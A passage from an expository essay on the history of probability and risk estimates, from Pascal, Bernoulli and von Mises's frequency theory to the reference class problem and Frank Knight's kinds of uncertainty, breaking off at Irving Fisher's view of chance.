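# Where the division of risk probabilities into frequencies, models and expert judgment came from

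## Two meanings of probability and three kinds of risk estimate

A risk estimate gives the probability of a harmful event, such as a ship sinking, a reactor leaking, or a forty-year-old man dying within ten years. Some of these probabilities come from counting past cases, some from calculation, and some from expert opinion. Philosophers, actuaries and engineers have sorted probabilities into kinds since the seventeenth century, but they have not all used the same criterion, and much confusion about risk comes from treating their divisions as the same.

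A standby pump in a power station sits idle until an emergency and must then start. To estimate how likely it is to fail, an engineer can look up the records for pumps of the same make. If they have attempted 4,000 starts and failed 8 times (all figures here are invented), her estimate is 2 in 1,000. This is a frequency estimate, a probability taken from how often something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Somebody has to choose the reference class, because the records don't determine which one is right. Pumps of that make in damp buildings may have failed more often, and this one pump's own record of 60 starts without a failure would give an estimate of zero.

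She can instead work from the parts. The pump will not start if its circuit breaker sticks (1 in 1,000), if its motor has failed (1 in 2,000), or if neither of its two start signals arrives (1 in 100 for each signal, so 1 in 10,000 for both if they fail independently). Because these probabilities are small, she can add them to get a total of about 1.6 in 1,000. This is a model estimate, a probability calculated from an account of how the event would come about. It requires no record of whole pumps failing, only figures for the parts, which usually come from counts. It also assumes that the signals fail independently. If both run through one cable duct, a flood there could stop both, and the true probability of losing both could be nearly 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

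Or she can ask the man who has looked after the pump for twenty years. He may put the probability at 1 in 300, because the pump stood unused through a wet winter and he did not like how it sounded in spring. A judgment estimate is a probability that a person states in this way, with or without a record of how they reached it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, relied mainly on a division much like this one, into inductive, deductive and subjective estimates. They argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI have no adequate basis of any of these kinds. The older and more famous division is between two meanings of the word "probability".

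### The two sides of probability after 1660

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known account of that division in his history *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). He argued that probability has had two sides since Europeans began to measure it, around 1660. Aleatory probability (from *alea*, Latin for a die) is chance in the world, which appears as stable frequencies, such as a fair die coming up six about one time in six. Epistemic probability is the degree of belief that evidence supports or that a person holds. A juror who says the accused is probably guilty is expressing a degree of belief, not claiming that he would turn out guilty in most repetitions of the trial.

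The aleatory side appears almost alone in the problem of points, which Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved in their letters of 1654. Two players have each staked 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds. They have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one, and they need to divide the 64 coins fairly. Pascal considered what would happen if they played one more round. If the leader won, he would take all 64 coins, and if he lost, the score would be level and he could claim 32. He is therefore sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of winning the other 32, so he should receive 48. The rules of the game fix every chance in the problem, and nobody has to weigh testimony or evidence.

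In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic*, a textbook by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, applied the same arithmetic to belief. Hacking considered it the first work to put numbers on something actually called probability. His chapter *Probability and the law (1665)* points out that the textbook's model was gaming. In its example, ten people each put in a crown and one takes the lot, so each player has nine degrees of probability of losing a crown against one degree of winning nine. Arnauld and Nicole recommended weighing ordinary hopes and fears the same way. Hacking warned against concluding that a numerical scale could only have come from games. Leibniz, then a young law student, was independently trying to put numbers on legal proof.

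Hacking's third case comes from the same year. The City of London had kept weekly bills of christenings and burials since 1603, mainly so that people could follow the plague. According to Hacking's chapter on political arithmetic, most readers looked at the foot of the bill to see whether burials had gone up or down, and at any strange deaths that week. The merchant John Graunt used the whole run of bills to draw inferences about life and death in the city, which he published.

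Hacking argued that the two sides of probability, belief and frequency, appeared together because of a change in what counted as evidence. An opinion had earlier been "probable" when it deserved approval, typically because a respected authority held it. Then people who read natural signs, such as physicians reading symptoms, came to trust a sign according to how often it had predicted correctly. A conclusion could now deserve approval because the sign supporting it had often been right, so on his account belief and frequency were two aspects of one concept from the start.

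Other historians have disputed the break at 1660. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell argued in 1979 that much older writers had already connected the probable with what usually happens; Cicero's textbook of rhetoric includes such a definition. James Franklin's *The Science of Conjecture* (2001) added far more evidence from the centuries before Pascal. Medieval lawyers graded evidence and invented the category of half-proof. Canon lawyers studied contracts whose fulfilment depended on chance, such as insurance and life annuities, and came to understand the pricing of risk well, though only in rough figures. By Franklin's account, people reasoned carefully about inconclusive evidence for many centuries before anyone calculated with it.

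Yet Franklin also reported that writers before 1660 used "probability" for the support that evidence lends to a conclusion, and saw no link between this and their modest work on dice and insurance. He described Graunt's work as a unique departure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* adds that no pre-modern notion of probability was numerical. So Hacking's thesis looks wrong about how old the epistemic meaning is, but roughly right about when the two meanings were joined, since people began to measure belief with the arithmetic of games in the decade or so after 1654. Franklin thought that writers who distinguished "almost certain" from "more likely than not" had made a real advance, and that attempts to put numbers on those grades do not always deserve praise.

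### Jacob Bernoulli's two routes to a chance

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli combined the lawyers' evidence and the gamblers' arithmetic in one theory. He died in 1705, and his book, *The Art of Conjecturing* (*Ars Conjectandi*), was not published until 1713 (Mattmüller 2014, *The difficult birth of stochastics*). It defines probability as a degree of certainty, a part of a whole. Bernoulli thought that all things past and future are completely certain in themselves. Once a die has left the thrower's hand, its position, speed and distance from the table fix how it will land. In his view, people call the fall of the die contingent and an eclipse necessary only because astronomers can calculate eclipses and nobody can calculate how a die will fall. Probability in his sense therefore measures human knowledge, even in a game of dice.

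He applied it first to a murder. Reliable witnesses saw from a distance that the killer in a crowd wore a black cloak, and four men in the crowd, including one called Gracchus, are wearing one. This evidence points to Gracchus in one case out of four. Bernoulli gave rules for combining several such arguments, and an example of how the rules can mislead. Suppose the witnesses also saw that the killer had red hair, and that Gracchus and two others have red hair, but neither of the other two wears a black cloak. The rule for combining independent arguments multiplies odds of 1 to 3 by odds of 1 to 2, giving odds of 1 to 6 on Gracchus's guilt, which makes him look innocent. But he is the only man with both the cloak and the hair, so he must be the killer. The mistake was to treat two features of one description as two separate arguments, and no calculation would have revealed it.

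All of this requires knowing the numbers of cases. That is easy for dice and lotteries, because their makers arranged for the cases to be few, definite and able to happen equally easily. A die has six similarly shaped faces and uniform weight, so there is no reason for one face to fall more often than another. Bernoulli called this finding the number of cases *a priori*, or beforehand. It is hopeless for most things that matter. Bernoulli asked who could count the diseases that may invade the body at each age, or determine how much more easily plague kills than dropsy.

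Bernoulli answered that people may find *a posteriori*, from results observed many times in similar circumstances, what they cannot find beforehand. In his example, someone has observed three hundred people of the same age and bodily type as a man called Titius, and two hundred of them died within ten years. One can then safely enough conclude that Titius has twice as many ways of dying within ten years as of surviving them. In the vocabulary used for the pump, the three hundred are a reference class and the conclusion is a frequency estimate. Bernoulli saw that choosing the class is difficult, though he had no name for the problem. He wrote that, in the abstract, only age matters to whether a man of twenty will outlive a man of sixty. But if the young man is Peter, who is sickly and intemperate, and the old man is Paul, who takes care of himself, Paul may well have the better prospects.

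Everyone already knew that more observations make a conclusion safer. Bernoulli asked the harder question of whether the probability of having found the true ratio keeps rising past any given level as observations accumulate, or whether there is a limit it can never pass. He imagined an urn holding 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones. Someone who does not know these numbers draws a token, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. The observed proportion of white will hardly ever be exactly three in five, so Bernoulli set limits on either side, 29/50 and 31/50, and asked how many draws would make the proportion more than 1,000 times as likely to fall within them as outside them.

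His proof expands a power of the binomial (r + s), where r stands for the white cases and s for the black. Each term of the expansion counts the ways of getting one particular number of white draws. The largest term belongs to the true ratio, and the terms shrink on both sides of it. Bernoulli showed that with enough draws the terms between the limits add up to more than c times all the terms outside them, for any c whatever. He then worked out how many draws are enough. Write the ratio as r = 30 and s = 20, so that t = r + s = 50 and the limits are (r − 1)/t and (r + 1)/t, and let c = 1,000. For the lower limit he needed a whole number m of at least

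log[c(r − 1)] / [log(s + 1) − log s] = log 29,000 / (log 21 − log 20),

which makes m = 211. The number of draws is then mt + (mrt − rt)/(s + 1) = 10,550 + 15,000 = 25,550. The matching sum for the upper limit gives 24,728, and the larger number covers both. Every further 5,708 draws multiply the odds by ten, so 31,258 draws give odds above 10,000 to 1 and 36,966 give odds above 100,000 to 1. There is no ceiling.

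The figure of 25,550 is much larger than necessary; the modern normal approximation gives about 6,500. Karl Pearson criticised Bernoulli's bound as crude in 1925, though Bing Sung, who translated this part of the book, thought the criticism unfair. For Bernoulli it was enough that some finite number would do, because this let him speak of moral certainty, meaning a certainty short of proof but sufficient for confident action. Franklin notes that the idea goes back to Jean Gerson around 1400. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the level of moral certainty by decree, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges could not favour one side.

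The theorem supports less than Bernoulli hoped in one respect, because it starts from an urn with known contents and predicts the draws that will probably come out of it. Someone studying mortality has the draws and wants to infer the urn's contents, and Bernoulli gave no argument for that inference. Leibniz raised another difficulty in letters to him: new diseases keep appearing, so the urn's contents change. Bernoulli conceded that nobody could reason from present observations to the time of the Patriarchs, but replied that one should then make new observations, just as one would if someone had changed the tokens in the urn. That is a fair answer where changes are slow and observations are easy to make.

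### From Poisson to Carnap

Bernoulli used one word for both the certainty that dice allow and the certainty that a bloodstained sword allows, but French mathematicians of the nineteenth century wanted separate words. Siméon-Denis Poisson, in his 1837 book on the probability of judicial verdicts, used "chance" for a property of the event itself, whether or not anyone knows of it, and "probability" for a person's reason to believe the event will happen. For example, every real coin is a little lopsided, so its chance of landing heads is almost surely not one half. But a person who has never seen the coin tossed, and does not know which way it leans, has no more reason to expect heads than tails, so for that person the probability is one half. After a thousand tosses, that person's probability will be close to the coin's chance, which stays the same throughout. In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot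 drew a similar line between objective probabilities, which measure how physically possible a thing is, and subjective ones, which depend on what a particular person happens to know.

A century later the German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap returned to the matter in "The Two Concepts of Probability" (1945). He thought that many of the people then arguing over the definition of probability did not really disagree, because they were defining different things. One concept, which he later called statistical probability, is the long-run relative frequency of a kind of event. The other, which he later called inductive probability, is the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis.

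Inductive probability in Carnap's sense is a logical relation between a hypothesis and evidence, not a frequency. It resembles entailment but comes in degrees. Anyone who understands the hypothesis and the evidence could in principle work out its value without new observations. If a forecaster claims that rain tomorrow has a low inductive probability given this morning's readings, a downpour tomorrow doesn't refute the claim, because it concerned only how far the readings supported rain. In contrast, a long enough run of throws can discredit the claim that a certain die has a statistical probability of 1/6 of showing a six.

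Carnap's inductive probability is a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, and it stays the same however strongly a person believes the hypothesis. Franklin's "logical probability" is the same notion, which he took from a line of writers that begins with John Maynard Keynes. Others have thought that Carnap should have chosen belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1980 that Carnap had done well to distinguish two concepts but had not chosen quite the right two. Lewis wanted to replace degree of confirmation with credence, a person's actual degree of belief, and long-run frequency with a chance that a single event could have. The epistemic side of Hacking's pair therefore covers at least two ideas. The statistician Leonard Savage separated them in 1954 and counted three views of probability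 where Carnap had counted two concepts.

### Interpretation and ground

Poisson, Cournot and Carnap all asked what a probability statement means. The possible answers, called interpretations, include a long-run frequency, a physical chance, a degree of support and a degree of belief. A ground is the evidence or reasoning someone offers for a particular number. Bernoulli's contrast between *a priori* and *a posteriori* is between two kinds of grounds, because probability meant a degree of certainty to him whether he got it from the faces of a die or from two hundred deaths. The three answers about the pump also differ in their grounds, and they don't settle what "2 in 1,000" means.

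People can base a probability on the same evidence and mean different things by it. One engineer reads 8 failures in 4,000 starts as an estimate of how often such pumps fail in the long run. Another accepts the same records and the same number, but uses the number to express how strongly she expects this pump to fail tonight. The maintenance man's 1 in 300 rests only on his judgment, yet he may well intend it as a guess at a physical fact, the pump's real tendency to fail, which a thousand test starts could support. Calling his estimate "subjective" is confusing because the word can describe either where the number came from or what it measures, and here only the source is subjective.

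Interpretation and ground are not wholly independent, however. Someone who takes probability to mean only frequency in a long series has trouble with single-event probabilities, which are given to one particular event. The pump, for example, will be called on only once tonight. Richard von Mises, a strict frequency theorist, held that such an event has no probability at all, so on his view no records, model or experienced mechanic could justify a number for it.

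## The frequency view and its refusal of single-event probabilities

Von Mises refused to assign probabilities to single events because he thought a probability belongs to a series of events, as a birth rate belongs to a population, and not because he thought the evidence was thin. To him, asking for the probability of one event was like asking for the birth rate of one woman.

The English logician John Venn had already worked out much of this position in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), which is about series whose members vary irregularly while the whole settles into a steady proportion. Nobody can tell how long a particular infant will live, but the share of infants who reach sixty hardly changes from one large group to the next. Venn held that this share is the probability itself, not just evidence for it.

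The frequency view has several strengths. Two people who disagree about a probability can keep counting, and the results will come to support one of them. The view explains why casinos and insurers can rely on their figures. It also rules out deriving a probability from ignorance, as when somebody who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of one half. Von Mises had a good reply to such reasoning. Most people, if asked where the centre of gravity of an unknown cube lies, will say that it is probably at the centre. The statistician Yap reports in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now* (2022) that von Mises traced this answer to their experience of many other cubes, most of them roughly uniform, not to their ignorance of this one. Von Mises accepted equal chances for a die only after a long series of throws, whereas Bernoulli had inferred them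 from its shape.

The ratios in real series change over time, however, as Leibniz had warned Bernoulli. Venn knew that the average length of life in England had changed over the centuries, and because the mathematics requires a constant ratio, he replaced the real series with an ideal one. He did not say exactly what properties such a series must have. Keynes complained in 1921 that he could find no careful statement of the frequency theory to criticise, according to EBSCO's research guide on von Mises. Von Mises had begun to supply one in technical papers of 1919, and he set it out at length in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928).

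### The collective

Von Mises restricted his theory to mass phenomena, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. Its basic object is the collective, which he described in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941) as an infinite sequence of observations, each with a definite result. Throwing a die for ever would give an endless series of numbers from one to six. Observing healthy men of forty gives a series of ones and zeros, a one for each man who reaches his next birthday and a zero for each who dies first.

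A series must meet two conditions to be a collective. Take a result A, such as a six, and let n(A) be the number of times it occurs in the first n observations. The relative frequency n(A)/n must approach a fixed limit as n grows without end, and that limit is the probability of A in the collective:

P(A) = lim n(A)/n, as n → ∞.

The other condition is disorder. In the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the frequency of ones tends to one half, but a gambler who bet on a one at every even-numbered place would never lose. Von Mises therefore required the limit to stay the same in any subsequence picked out by a place selection, a rule that keeps or discards the nth result based only on n and the earlier results. "Keep each throw that follows a six" is a place selection, and so is "keep each throw whose position in the sequence is prime". "Keep the sixes" is not, because it depends on the result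 being selected. In effect, von Mises required that no gambling system should work, and he based this requirement on experience of actual games.

If "any rule" means literally any, no mixed series of ones and zeros can meet the condition, because some rule will pick exactly the places where its ones fall. The mathematicians Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland solved this problem by fixing a list of rules in advance. The list may be infinite, as long as its rules can be numbered first, second, third and so on. For any such list, infinitely many series keep the same limits under every rule on it. A series is therefore random relative to a list of rules.

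Every calculation in this theory derives frequencies from other frequencies. Suppose a player wins 0.6 of her games in the long run and the games are grouped into sets of three. Because the series is random, the frequencies can be multiplied. She wins all three games with frequency 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with frequency 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so she wins 0.648 of the sets. That figure is only as accurate as the 0.6, which had to come from observation. Von Mises could accept a model estimate on these terms. Adding the figures for the pump's breaker, motor and signal failures would give a sound statement about such pumps in the long run, if those figures were long-run frequencies too.

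### Mr. X and his classes

Von Mises's main example of a misused probability came from life insurance. A company has records of men whom it insured before they were forty, after a complete medical examination and at the normal premium. A fraction 0.011 of them died in their forty-first year. Von Mises accepted 0.011 as an estimate of the probability of death in this group, but he called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X, a member of the group, has a probability of 0.011 of dying in the next year.

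In his review of the book, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) distinguished two grounds for this denial. One is that such a statement is meaningless by definition, and the other is that the man belongs to many classes. Only the second might persuade someone who uses the word "probability" differently, because it does not depend on what the word means.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose Mr. X is a married smoker and roofer whose father died young. The overall rate is von Mises's, and the other figures here are invented.

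| Class to which Mr. X belongs | Men observed | Deaths within the year | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insured men of his age | 80,000 | 880 | 11 |
| Married men | 60,000 | 540 | 9 |
| Smokers | 20,000 | 340 | 17 |
| Married smokers | 14,000 | 196 | 14 |
| Married smokers whose fathers died before fifty | 400 | 8 | 20 |
| Roofers among those 400 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All six rates are correct, and Mr. X belongs to all six classes. The requirement of randomness does not determine which class to use. A place selection may depend on a man's position in the series and on what happened to the men before him, but not on whether he smokes. The series of all insured men can therefore be a collective even though the smokers in it die at a higher rate.

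Venn had seen the same difficulty. He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira and that nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. If John Smith is a consumptive Englishman, the two frequencies support opposite advice on whether he should go.

Von Mises argued that we cannot find Mr. X's true probability of death by taking more and more of his characteristics into account, because this process has no end and finally leaves a class containing Mr. X alone. A blog post on the book, *von Mises* (2014), objects that a class is defined by a description, which indefinitely many people could fit even if only one living person does, so only the shortage of data stops the narrowing. That is a fair criticism of von Mises's wording, but it does not produce a death rate for people exactly like Mr. X, since nobody has observed any others.

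Von Mises also applied the dependence of probability on classes to a dispute among statisticians over confidence intervals and Bayes's rule. An example with invented figures shows his point. Urn A holds nine white balls and one black, and urn B holds nine black and one white. Someone secretly picks an urn and draws a ball, and a guesser who sees only the ball says "A" if it is white and "B" if it is black. Over all rounds the guesser is right nine times in ten, however often the other person picks each urn. Suppose the other person picks A only one time in ten. In 100 rounds about 9 white balls come from A and 9 from B, so the guess is right in only half the rounds with a white ball. The probability that the guess is right is therefore 0.9 in the series of all rounds and 0.5 in the series of rounds with a white ball. Von Mises thought that confidence intervals used the first sort of series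 and Bayes's rule the second, so he saw no contradiction between them.

### Reichenbach's posits and Popper's propensities

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach also defined probability as a limiting frequency, but he wanted the theory to guide decisions about single cases. In *The Theory of Probability*, published in German in 1935 and in English in 1949, he recommended using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. For Mr. X this is probably the class of married smokers, with 14 deaths per 1,000. The class of 400 men is narrower, but at the rate for married smokers we would expect five or six deaths among them, so eight could easily be due to chance.

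Reichenbach said that people deal with a single case by making a posit, a statement they treat as true without knowing whether it is. The insurer posits that Mr. X will survive the year. If it posits the same for every married smoker of his age, it will be right about 986 times in 1,000, and that success rate is the reason to make the posit in his case. On this view, 0.014 is not a property of Mr. X, and talk of his own probability is a convenient fiction that gets its meaning from the class.

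This is good practical advice, but it leaves two gaps. The records do not determine how many deaths make a statistic reliable, so two careful analysts may stop at different rows of the table. Sometimes the narrower class has no records at all. If the company had kept figures for married men and for smokers, but not for men who were both, it would have rates of 9 and 17 per 1,000 but could not calculate the rate for married smokers. Reichenbach accepted this and could only advise collecting more cases. An insurer can tolerate both gaps because it makes the same posit thousands of times. In *Human Action*, Richard's brother, the economist Ludwig von Mises, based his distinction between class probability and case probability partly on insurance.

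Karl Popper, who had earlier held a frequency theory, argued in the 1950s that a single event can have a probability. He imagined a very long series of throws of a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the series remains one quarter, yet the probability of a six on each fair throw in it is plainly one sixth. A frequency theorist will say that the fair throws belong to a different series, the throws of the fair die. Popper thought that a theorist who replies this way accepts that probability depends on the conditions that produce the throws. He concluded that probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce certain results with certain frequencies, and that this tendency exists even if the set-up operates only once.

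The propensity theory allows a single throw to have a probability, but it is less clear what probability it gives Mr. X. The set-up might be an insured man of forty, a married smoker of forty, or the complete state of his body and surroundings this morning. The complete state will never recur, so no frequency could test a claim about its propensity, and any less complete description brings back the problem of choosing a class. *The propensity theory* (2007), an article in the journal *Synthese*, lists this as one of the theory's two problems. The other is named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A disease has a tendency to produce a positive test, and a doctor can use the rules of probability to calculate the probability of disease given a positive test. But the test has no tendency to produce the disease, so some ordinary probabilities do not seem to be propensities.

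### Hájek's criticisms

Popper's die shows that a frequency and a probability can differ. The philosopher Alan Hájek collected many more such cases in two papers of fifteen arguments each. In *“Mises redux” — Redux*, Hájek (1996) argued against the idea that a probability is the frequency in some actual, finite set of events. On that definition, a coin tossed once and then melted down had a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin never tossed has none. A coin tossed an odd number of times could not be fair, because the tosses could not divide equally between heads and tails.

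Defining probability as the limit in an infinite series avoids these results, but nobody has ever observed an infinite series. The claim must be about what would happen if the tosses went on for ever, and Hájek's second paper asked what could make such a claim true. The limit also depends on the order of the outcomes. Rearranging a series that contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails can make the frequency of heads tend to any value from 0 to 1. It also seems that a fair coin could land heads on every toss for ever.

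Von Mises had answered a version of that last objection in 1941. His opponents wanted to say that a fair die might show anything in the long run, but is almost certain to show a six one time in six. He replied that "almost certain" already assumes a way of measuring sets of series, and that there are countless ways to do it. On one common measure, the frequency of ones tends to one half in almost every series of zeros and ones. Applied to a die, with one for a six and zero for anything else, this would make it almost certain that sixes come up half the time. The reply shows that his opponents need some notion of probability before they talk about long runs, but not that they are wrong to want one. Popper, for example, was willing to start from propensities.

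Von Mises answered the complaint that actual series are finite by pointing out that actual straight lines are finite too, and geometry still uses infinite ones. Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, reports a rough consensus among philosophers that such replies cannot save frequentism as an account of what probabilities are. Steeger distinguishes an idealization, which is a distinct model that resembles its target, from an approximation, which is an inexact description of the target itself. He thinks Hájek's arguments are excellent reasons not to use limiting frequencies as idealizations, but no reason to stop using them as approximations. Von Mises seems to have used them as idealizations, since he compared his theory with geometry and described the collective as a theoretical model, so the arguments would count against him but not against statisticians who use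 a long-run frequency as a rough description of a real process.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that interpretations of probability that give up frequencies still face versions of the reference class problem. Someone who counts equally possible cases must first choose how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who takes probability to be the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, as Carnap did, gets one value from the evidence that Mr. X is insured and another from the evidence that he also smokes. A propensity theorist has to choose a set-up. A subjectivist can have a degree of belief that Mr. X will die without choosing a reference class, but Hájek replied that if beliefs need only be consistent with each other, the theory doesn't explain why anyone should be guided by them. If beliefs must also follow known frequencies, the believer has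 to decide which frequencies.

Hájek's own proposal was to treat every probability as conditional. The probability of death given that a man is an insured smoker has a single value, but "the probability of death" with no condition has none, so there is no puzzle about which value is the true one. Hájek admitted that this leaves the practical question open, because Mr. X still has to decide which condition to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a related point against a philosopher who wanted to treat individual probabilities as degrees of belief instead of propensities. Changing the interpretation does not settle which objective facts should constrain the belief.

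Statisticians have made more progress with large numbers of predictions than with single ones. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when one system makes predictions about many people at once, but cannot solve it for any one person. No finite body of data could identify a reference class that stays uniform however one divides it, or even confirm that somebody had found one.

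### Having no probability and having no data

When someone says that nobody can put a probability on an event, they may mean that the event belongs to no series, so the word does not apply, or that nobody has observed its series for long enough. Von Mises illustrated the first meaning with the question whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. The evidence that Napoleon existed is overwhelming, but von Mises still declined to apply his theory to the question because it belongs to no series. He was content for people to call things probable in everyday speech, just as they use "energy" in ways that physicists do not.

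The three roofers in the table are a case of missing data. The company could observe more such men, and meanwhile it could offer a rough figure with wide margins of error. Observing even 80,000 men would give only an estimate, since no finite run of observations fixes the limit of an infinite series. How many observations are enough depends on how much error one can tolerate.

It is sometimes unclear whether an event lacks a probability or only lacks data. The maiden voyage of a ship with a new kind of hull will happen only once, but so will Mr. X's forty-first year. If the relevant series is the maiden voyages of all ships, there are plenty of records. If it is the maiden voyages of ships with this hull, the series may have an unknown frequency, or it may not exist, depending on whether voyages that nobody will ever make can count as members. Von Mises's definition requires an endless series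 but does not say how similar its members must be, so a frequency theorist has to decide this before classifying the voyage.

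## Frank Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, published seven years before von Mises's book, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) divided probabilities into kinds by how similar the cases in a class are.

Knight wanted to explain why real businesses earn profits. In a perfectly competitive economy, the price of a product falls to what it costs to make, leaving no profit. He argued that profits arise because a business hires workers and buys materials at prices fixed in advance, then sells the product later at a price it can only anticipate. If everyone could foresee that price, competition would remove the profit.

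But not every kind of ignorance produces profit. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but roughly the same proportion burst every year, so he treats breakage as a cost, like labour, and passes it on to his customers. Knight therefore had to work out which kinds of ignorance a business can treat as a cost, which led him to the theory of probability.

### Dice, buildings and a factory

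An a priori probability comes from calculation. If we know that a die is perfect, we can work out that each face has one chance in six. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to check this by throwing the die a few hundred thousand times, since nobody would accept the result as evidence about the true probability. He considered such judgments as secure as mathematics, but thought they almost never occurred in business.

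A statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can work out from general principles what proportion of a region's buildings will burn down by accident in a year, so an insurer has to tabulate past fires. Knight observed that people will say the chance of rolling a six is "really" one in six, even for a single throw, but that nobody would confidently give one building a real chance of burning on a particular day. In effect, he agreed with von Mises about Mr. X but not about a single throw of a die.

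Insurers also use judgment within their classes. An inspector can often see that a building is more dangerous than others in its class, and roughly by how much. Insurers therefore adjust the rates for individual buildings as well as dividing their classes more finely. Knight doubted that these two procedures were ultimately different.

An estimate, in Knight's sense, is a probability with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer considering a large investment to expand his works' capacity. The manufacturer measures what he can, but he finally has to judge how the expansion will turn out. Nobody can calculate the probability that his judgment is wrong, as one can calculate the probability of a die roll. Nobody can find it by counting similar expansions either, because there are too few.

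Knight's a priori and statistical kinds correspond to Bernoulli's two ways of finding a chance, and Knight added a third, the estimate. None of the three quite covers the engineer's calculation for the standby pump, which combines figures counted for the parts. His a priori probabilities start from equally likely cases, and he gave theory only a small role in supplementing the records of business hazards.

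### How alike the cases are

Knight separated the three kinds by how uniform a class of cases one can form. Throws of a perfect die are identical except for factors that nothing determines. Buildings in one insurance class differ in age, use and much else. The manufacturer's decision has hardly any similar cases to group it with.

Knight borrowed an example of what goes wrong when a class is too mixed. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the US population, but this did not show that the Philippines were healthier. The US population includes infants and old people, who die at much higher rates than young men.

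Actuaries deal with this problem by dividing their classes, but Knight saw a paradox in dividing them until each was perfectly uniform. If natural laws hold without exception, men who were exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances would all die at the same moment. The outcome for every member of a perfectly uniform class would therefore be certain, and the same would be true of throws of dice.

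Knight escaped the paradox by supposing that some factors are truly indeterminate. On his view, people expect heads and tails equally because they know there is no reason for either, not merely because they know of none. His evidence was that long series of throws usually come out as calculated, and that when they don't, people look for a cause such as a loaded die and generally find one. This evidence is weak, because many small, fully determined causes could produce the same results. He admitted that he could not rule out that the primeval nebula had already fixed every result at the Monte Carlo roulette tables.

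Knight called the distinction between statistical probabilities and estimates "a matter of degree only", and it doesn't depend on this argument. Insurers' classes are never perfectly uniform, and a judgment probably always has some basis for comparison. Anyone who accepts a loose enough similarity can form a class for any event. The manufacturer, for example, could ask what proportion of all factory extensions have succeeded.

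Knight found it hard to imagine anyone basing this decision on such a figure, though he thought the method might have some value elsewhere. He was certain that the manufacturer would give far more weight to his own opinion of his judgment. This claim about what businessmen do is a poor reason to ignore the proportion. Knight himself wrote in the next chapter that people believe too readily in their own luck, especially when the outcome depends on the quality of their judgment.

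### Confidence and track records

Knight argued that the manufacturer estimates both how the expansion will turn out and how likely that estimate is to be right. His decision depends as much on the second estimate as on the first, so he may reasonably do nothing if he expects a large gain but has little confidence in his forecast.

The original estimate may itself be a probability. Knight said that the uncertainty a person feels is then the product of two ratios, the estimated chance and the person's confidence in that estimate. Suppose the manufacturer thinks that a new product has a 0.8 chance of selling and that there is a 0.75 chance he has understood the market. Multiplying these gives 0.6, but this leaves out the possibility that he has misunderstood the market and the product sells anyway. If its chance of selling in that case is 0.4, the total is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Knight's arithmetic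 was too simple, but his reason for keeping the two judgments separate still holds, because two people can both say 0.7 when one has studied the market for years and the other has guessed. Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* came out in the same year, called the amount of evidence behind a probability its "weight".

Statistics can also support confidence in a judgment. The manufacturer's decision may be unlike any other decision about a factory, but it is one of many he has made. Knight pointed out that people can therefore treat one person's judgments in all sorts of situations as a class. For example, if a hypothetical manager has made forty sales forecasts and thirty were right, the manager's frequency of correct forecasts is three in four, even when the next product is entirely new.

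Knight thought that an astounding number of decisions rested on this kind of reasoning, although people seldom do the count. He called the ability to judge correctly the main thing that makes a man useful in business. Langlois and Cosgel (1993) argue in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* that his theory of the corporation depends on it. People who can't assess each business decision can still assess the person who will make it, and Knight wrote that "business judgment is chiefly judgment of men".

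Using a track record also requires choosing a reference class. Knight noted that people judge someone's ability within a more or less defined field, since a man who predicts customers well may be hopeless at predicting machines. Somebody must therefore decide which of the manager's forecasts to count. Thirty correct forecasts about familiar products may also be a poor guide to a new one. According to Knight, a record also mixes the quality of a person's judgment, which is fairly stable, with accidents that vary from one decision to the next, and nobody can measure the two separately.

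Knight ended the chapter with a stronger claim than his argument justifies. He wrote that there is no way at all to group opinions uniformly enough to find the true probability that one is correct, and that to speak of such a probability objectively is "meaningless and fatally misleading". But he had just described a way to group them, and his argument supports only the conclusion that the groups are usually too mixed to yield a reliable figure.

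### The dispute with Irving Fisher

The economist Irving Fisher had argued in 1906 that chance is always an estimate. He imagined a man who holds a coin in his closed hand and asks his neighbour for the chance that heads is up. The neighbour says one half. The man then looks and sees heads, so for him no chance remains, but the neighbour, who hasn't seen the coin, still says one half. Since the coin stayed the same, Fisher concluded that chance is a measure of ignorance and differs from person to person. He described the gold in an unexplored mine as a coin in nature's closed hand. A geologist will estimate the chance of a rich vein differently from an ordinary man because he knows more.

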